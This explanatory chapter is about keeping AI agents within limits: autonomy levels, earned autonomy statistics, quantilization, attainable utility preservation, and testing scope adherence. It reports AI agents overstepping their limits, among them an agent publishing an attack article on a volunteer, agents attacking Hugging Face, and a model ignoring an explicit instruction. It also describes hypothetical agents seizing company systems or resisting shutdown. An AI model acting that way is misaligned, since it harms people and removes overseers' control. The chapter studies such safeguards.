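Software can enforce about half of the statement, however the agent interprets it. The company can give the agent no access to the payment system, cap its computing budget, reject a sixth proposal and revoke its account on Friday evening. But the agent has to judge whether a notice concerns another team's work, so the manager should check a sample of the help page edits even though they need no approval.

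### Five levels of user involvement

A scope sets limits for particular actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead classify whole agents by how much they involve the user. They name each level after the user's role. The last two columns below apply the scale to the complaints agent and the support manager:

| User's role | Who leads the work | Approval of proposals | Approval of actions |
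|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs and the agent helps on request | Not needed, because she chooses the tasks | She decides each step |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and either can take over | They agree on tasks together | She can change or take over any step |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for her knowledge and preferences | She comments on plans before the agent continues | Rarely needed |
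| Approver | The agent works alone except in risky or preset cases | Only for kinds she has listed | Only for kinds she has listed |
| Observer | The agent works alone while she watches | None | None, but she can switch it off |

A manager can treat an agent's proposals and actions differently, so a single level of autonomy doesn't fully describe an agent that proposes its own work. She might want to discuss every proposal, as a consultant would, but let the agent carry out the ones she accepts and ask her only before spending money. Or she might let it start any task it proposes but require her approval for every message it sends to a customer.

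The second arrangement would have protected Shambaugh from MJ Rathbun's article. It works when only a few identifiable actions are dangerous. Approving proposals works better when the risk is wasted effort, because no single step in a pointless three-week project looks alarming.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A company can run a very capable model with the user as operator, or a weak one with the user as observer. Cursor's browser agents worked at the observer level, because people could stop the run but not redirect it. Cursor's commercial product asks the user to approve a plan first.

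They also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level at which an agent may run, given what it can do and where it operates. The certificate would have to cover the harness and tools as well as the model, because an agent that can only draft letters is much safer at the observer level than one that also has access to payments.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

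Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued against developing agents at the top of such scales in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked their company. They use "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set in advance.

Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over. A reader misled by a language model's false statement may still catch the mistake, but an agent can act on the same falsehood, and its later actions then build on the error. Access to private data adds the risk of a leak, and if an agent can run new code, nobody can list beforehand what it might do. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents are useful, but they think people can get much of the benefit from systems that leave some control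 with a human.

In 1980, American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Officers compared the report with other warning systems and found that it was wrong. The example supports human control under favourable conditions, because the officers had independent information and a strong reason to pay attention. A manager approving her sixtieth proposal of the day has neither, so human approval doesn't always provide the protection that the 1980 case suggests.

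A common reply is that people can widen an agent's autonomy as it proves reliable, which is how Anthropic's teams describe their own practice. How far this goes depends on how serious the possible mistakes are and how often the agent gets a chance to make them. If the true chance of a serious mistake is *p* per decision, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent decisions is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a record of *n* decisions without a mistake rules out mistake rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

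Suppose the complaints agent has handled 500 refunds without a bad one. Its true error rate could still be 0.6%. At 100 refunds a day, that would be about three bad refunds in a five-day week. The company can tolerate this when refunds are capped at £20, and it will soon notice the mistakes and learn more about the error rate.

The same method fails for rare disasters. If the manager wants to rule out a one in 100,000 chance that the agent deletes the customer database, she needs about 300,000 decisions without a deletion, made under conditions like those the agent will meet later. A new model or tool would reset the count. Earned autonomy is therefore a good answer to Mitchell and colleagues for frequent, minor and visible mistakes, but a weak one for rare and severe mistakes. For those, it is better to remove the agent's access to the database or keep copies it can't reach.

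The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because an agent that earns freedom one kind of task at a time, within limits that people can enforce, never becomes fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense. They would object if the company eventually removed the last limit.

### Quantilization: choosing well without choosing the best

Written limits protect only against dangers that people have foreseen. Researchers have also tried to design agents that pursue their objectives less aggressively, so that fewer unforeseen dangers turn into disasters. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, proposed one such design in *Quantilizers* (2016).

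A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest score. If the score is wrong about even one option, and the error makes that option look best, the maximiser will pick it. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, meaning a range of options and probabilities that rarely leads to harm. For the complaints agent, this could be the kinds of proposal that experienced support staff make. The quantilizer then does three things:

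1. It ranks the options in the trusted distribution by score.
2. It keeps the best fraction *q*, such as the top tenth.
3. It picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely proposals. One of them is to hide the complaint form, which would harm customers but cut the number of complaints almost to zero, so it scores highest. A maximiser always chooses it. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring proposals, so it chooses the harmful one 1 time in 100. Picking from all 1,000 would lower the risk to 1 in 1,000, but the agent would then ignore the score.

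Taylor's guarantee follows from the fact that keeping only the top fraction *q* can raise the probability of any option by a factor of 1/*q* at most. If *γ(a)* is the probability of option *a* in the trusted distribution, and *Q(a)* is the probability that the quantilizer chooses it, then

*Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q*

Multiplying both sides by the harm that each option causes, and adding up all the options, gives

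*expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution*

This limit holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful. The complaint form is the worst case because the harmful option has the highest score. That option's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, exactly the factor of ten that the formula allows.

#### Repeated choices

The guarantee covers a single choice, and an agent with a standing objective keeps choosing. Over 100 independent choices at *q* = 0.1, the chance of hiding the complaint form at least once is

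*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63*

or about 63%. To bring this below 10%, the manager would have to raise *q* to about 0.95. The agent would then discard only the worst 5% of proposals and pick at random from the rest, which is hardly choosing at all.

A quantilizer can increase the risk of a harm more when the harm takes several steps. Suppose hiding the form takes three steps, and support staff would take each of them 1 time in 10, so they would complete all three 1 time in 1,000. If each step scores highest when the agent reaches it, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always takes all three and hides the form. The agent could avoid this by choosing a whole week's plan at once, since the guarantee would then cover the week. But the company would need a trusted distribution of weekly plans, which is much harder to get than one of single proposals.

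The trusted distribution also limits how useful the agent can be. If the distribution includes only what support staff would suggest, the agent will never propose anything else. People give an agent an open objective largely because it may notice things they have missed. Widening the distribution to include the agent's own new ideas restores that benefit but gives people less reason to trust the distribution.

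### Attainable utility preservation: a penalty for changing what is possible

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, take a different approach. Their agent still maximises a score, but it loses points for actions that greatly change its ability to achieve other goals. The score for taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)*

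*R* is the ordinary reward for the task, and *λ* sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty is

*Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

Each *i* is an auxiliary goal, which nobody has asked the agent to pursue. *Qᵢ(s, a)* measures how well the agent could achieve that goal after taking action *a*, and *Qᵢ(s, ∅)* measures the same after doing nothing for one step. *Scale(s)* is the sum of the values for doing nothing, so the penalty doesn't depend on the units.

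The penalty uses absolute values, so it counts gains as well as losses in what the agent could do next. An agent can incur a large penalty by destroying something, which removes options, or by acquiring money or access, which adds them. This makes the method relevant to instrumental convergence, because resources that would help with almost any goal raise many of the *Q* values at once.

Suppose the complaints agent has two auxiliary goals, and could achieve each of them to a value of 10 if it did nothing. The scale is therefore 20. With *λ* = 10, three possible actions compare as follows:

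| Action | Reward | Values for the two other goals | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one line of the tracking page | 5 | 10 and 9 | 1 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Delete the tracking system and write a new one | 6 | 4 and 8 | 8 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Take control of every company system, then fix the page | 7 | 18 and 16 | 14 | 7 − 7 = 0 |

The agent would take control of every system if it considered only the reward, but with the penalty it corrects one line instead. In this example, any *λ* above about 3.1 leads to the same choice, but a very high *λ* would stop the agent from doing anything useful.

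Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid-shaped worlds. Their agents completed simple tasks without disabling their off-switch or pushing a box into a corner where it would be stuck. The auxiliary goals were random, which suggests that people don't have to work out which goals matter. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reduced side effects in a larger game world using just one randomly generated auxiliary goal.

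Company work is much harder to model than a grid world, where an agent can learn the *Q* values from experience. Nobody knows how to reliably estimate how well a language-model agent could achieve an arbitrary goal after sending a particular email. The penalty also measures the agent's own abilities, not other people's interests. Publishing an attack on a volunteer barely changes what an agent can do next, so the penalty for MJ Rathbun's article might have been close to zero.

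#### What counts as doing nothing

The penalty depends on the baseline, the situation with which the agent compares the results of its action. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Suppose the complaints agent set up a routine yesterday that emails 500 customers every morning. Today, doing nothing means letting the routine run. The agent receives no penalty for the emails that go out, and could even receive one for stopping them.

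The agent could instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The emails would then count against it every morning, but so would its good work. If the agent fixed the tracking page last week, it could reduce its penalty by putting the fault back, because that would make the world more like the one in which it never acted.

Basing the penalty on how much the world differs from its starting state causes another problem. When the colleague in logistics rewrites the tracking page herself, the penalty would count her edit as a change, so the agent would have a reason to stop her. A company that used such a penalty would have to decide which of these mistakes it could tolerate.

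### Limits in use, and whether models keep to them

Companies already use written scopes, approval steps, restricted access and spending caps, and the software around an agent can enforce several of them. Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels are useful for describing products, but autonomy certificates are still a proposal. No major developer appears to sell an agent built on quantilization or attainable utility preservation.

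Developers often have a model generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, a technique close to quantilization. Picking the best of ten raises the probability of any answer by at most a factor of ten, the same limit as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. However, the guarantee depends on how good the model generating the answers is, and developers mostly use the technique to improve quality.

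The evidence that models keep to a written scope is mixed. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec and is exploring new training methods to change this. In the 2026 incidents, one model clearly violated an explicit instruction about where to post its results, and other agents exceeded their task and recognised that they were doing so. However, the UK AI Security Institute reportedly found unauthorised actions in only a small share of its test runs, and the newer models in Menon and colleagues' simulated investment fund kept to their goal under pressure. But a model can keep to its goal and still ignore limits on how to reach it, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

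*Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that OpenAI has published prompts it uses to test whether models follow its Model Spec. A short prompt can test whether a model proposes sensible limits before booking a trip, but not whether it still respects them after three days. OpenAI found that its models tended to lose track of their instructions during long runs.

A company can test whether its own agent stays within its written scope by running it on a copy of the company's systems for as long as a real session would last. Some of the problems planted in the copy should have an easy solution just outside the scope, such as a £25 refund when the limit is £20, and a few should have no permitted solution. The company should count how often the agent exceeds the scope without asking, and how often it asks about things it was already allowed to do. The second count matters because an agent that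 asks about everything would never exceed its scope but would take up the manager's whole day.
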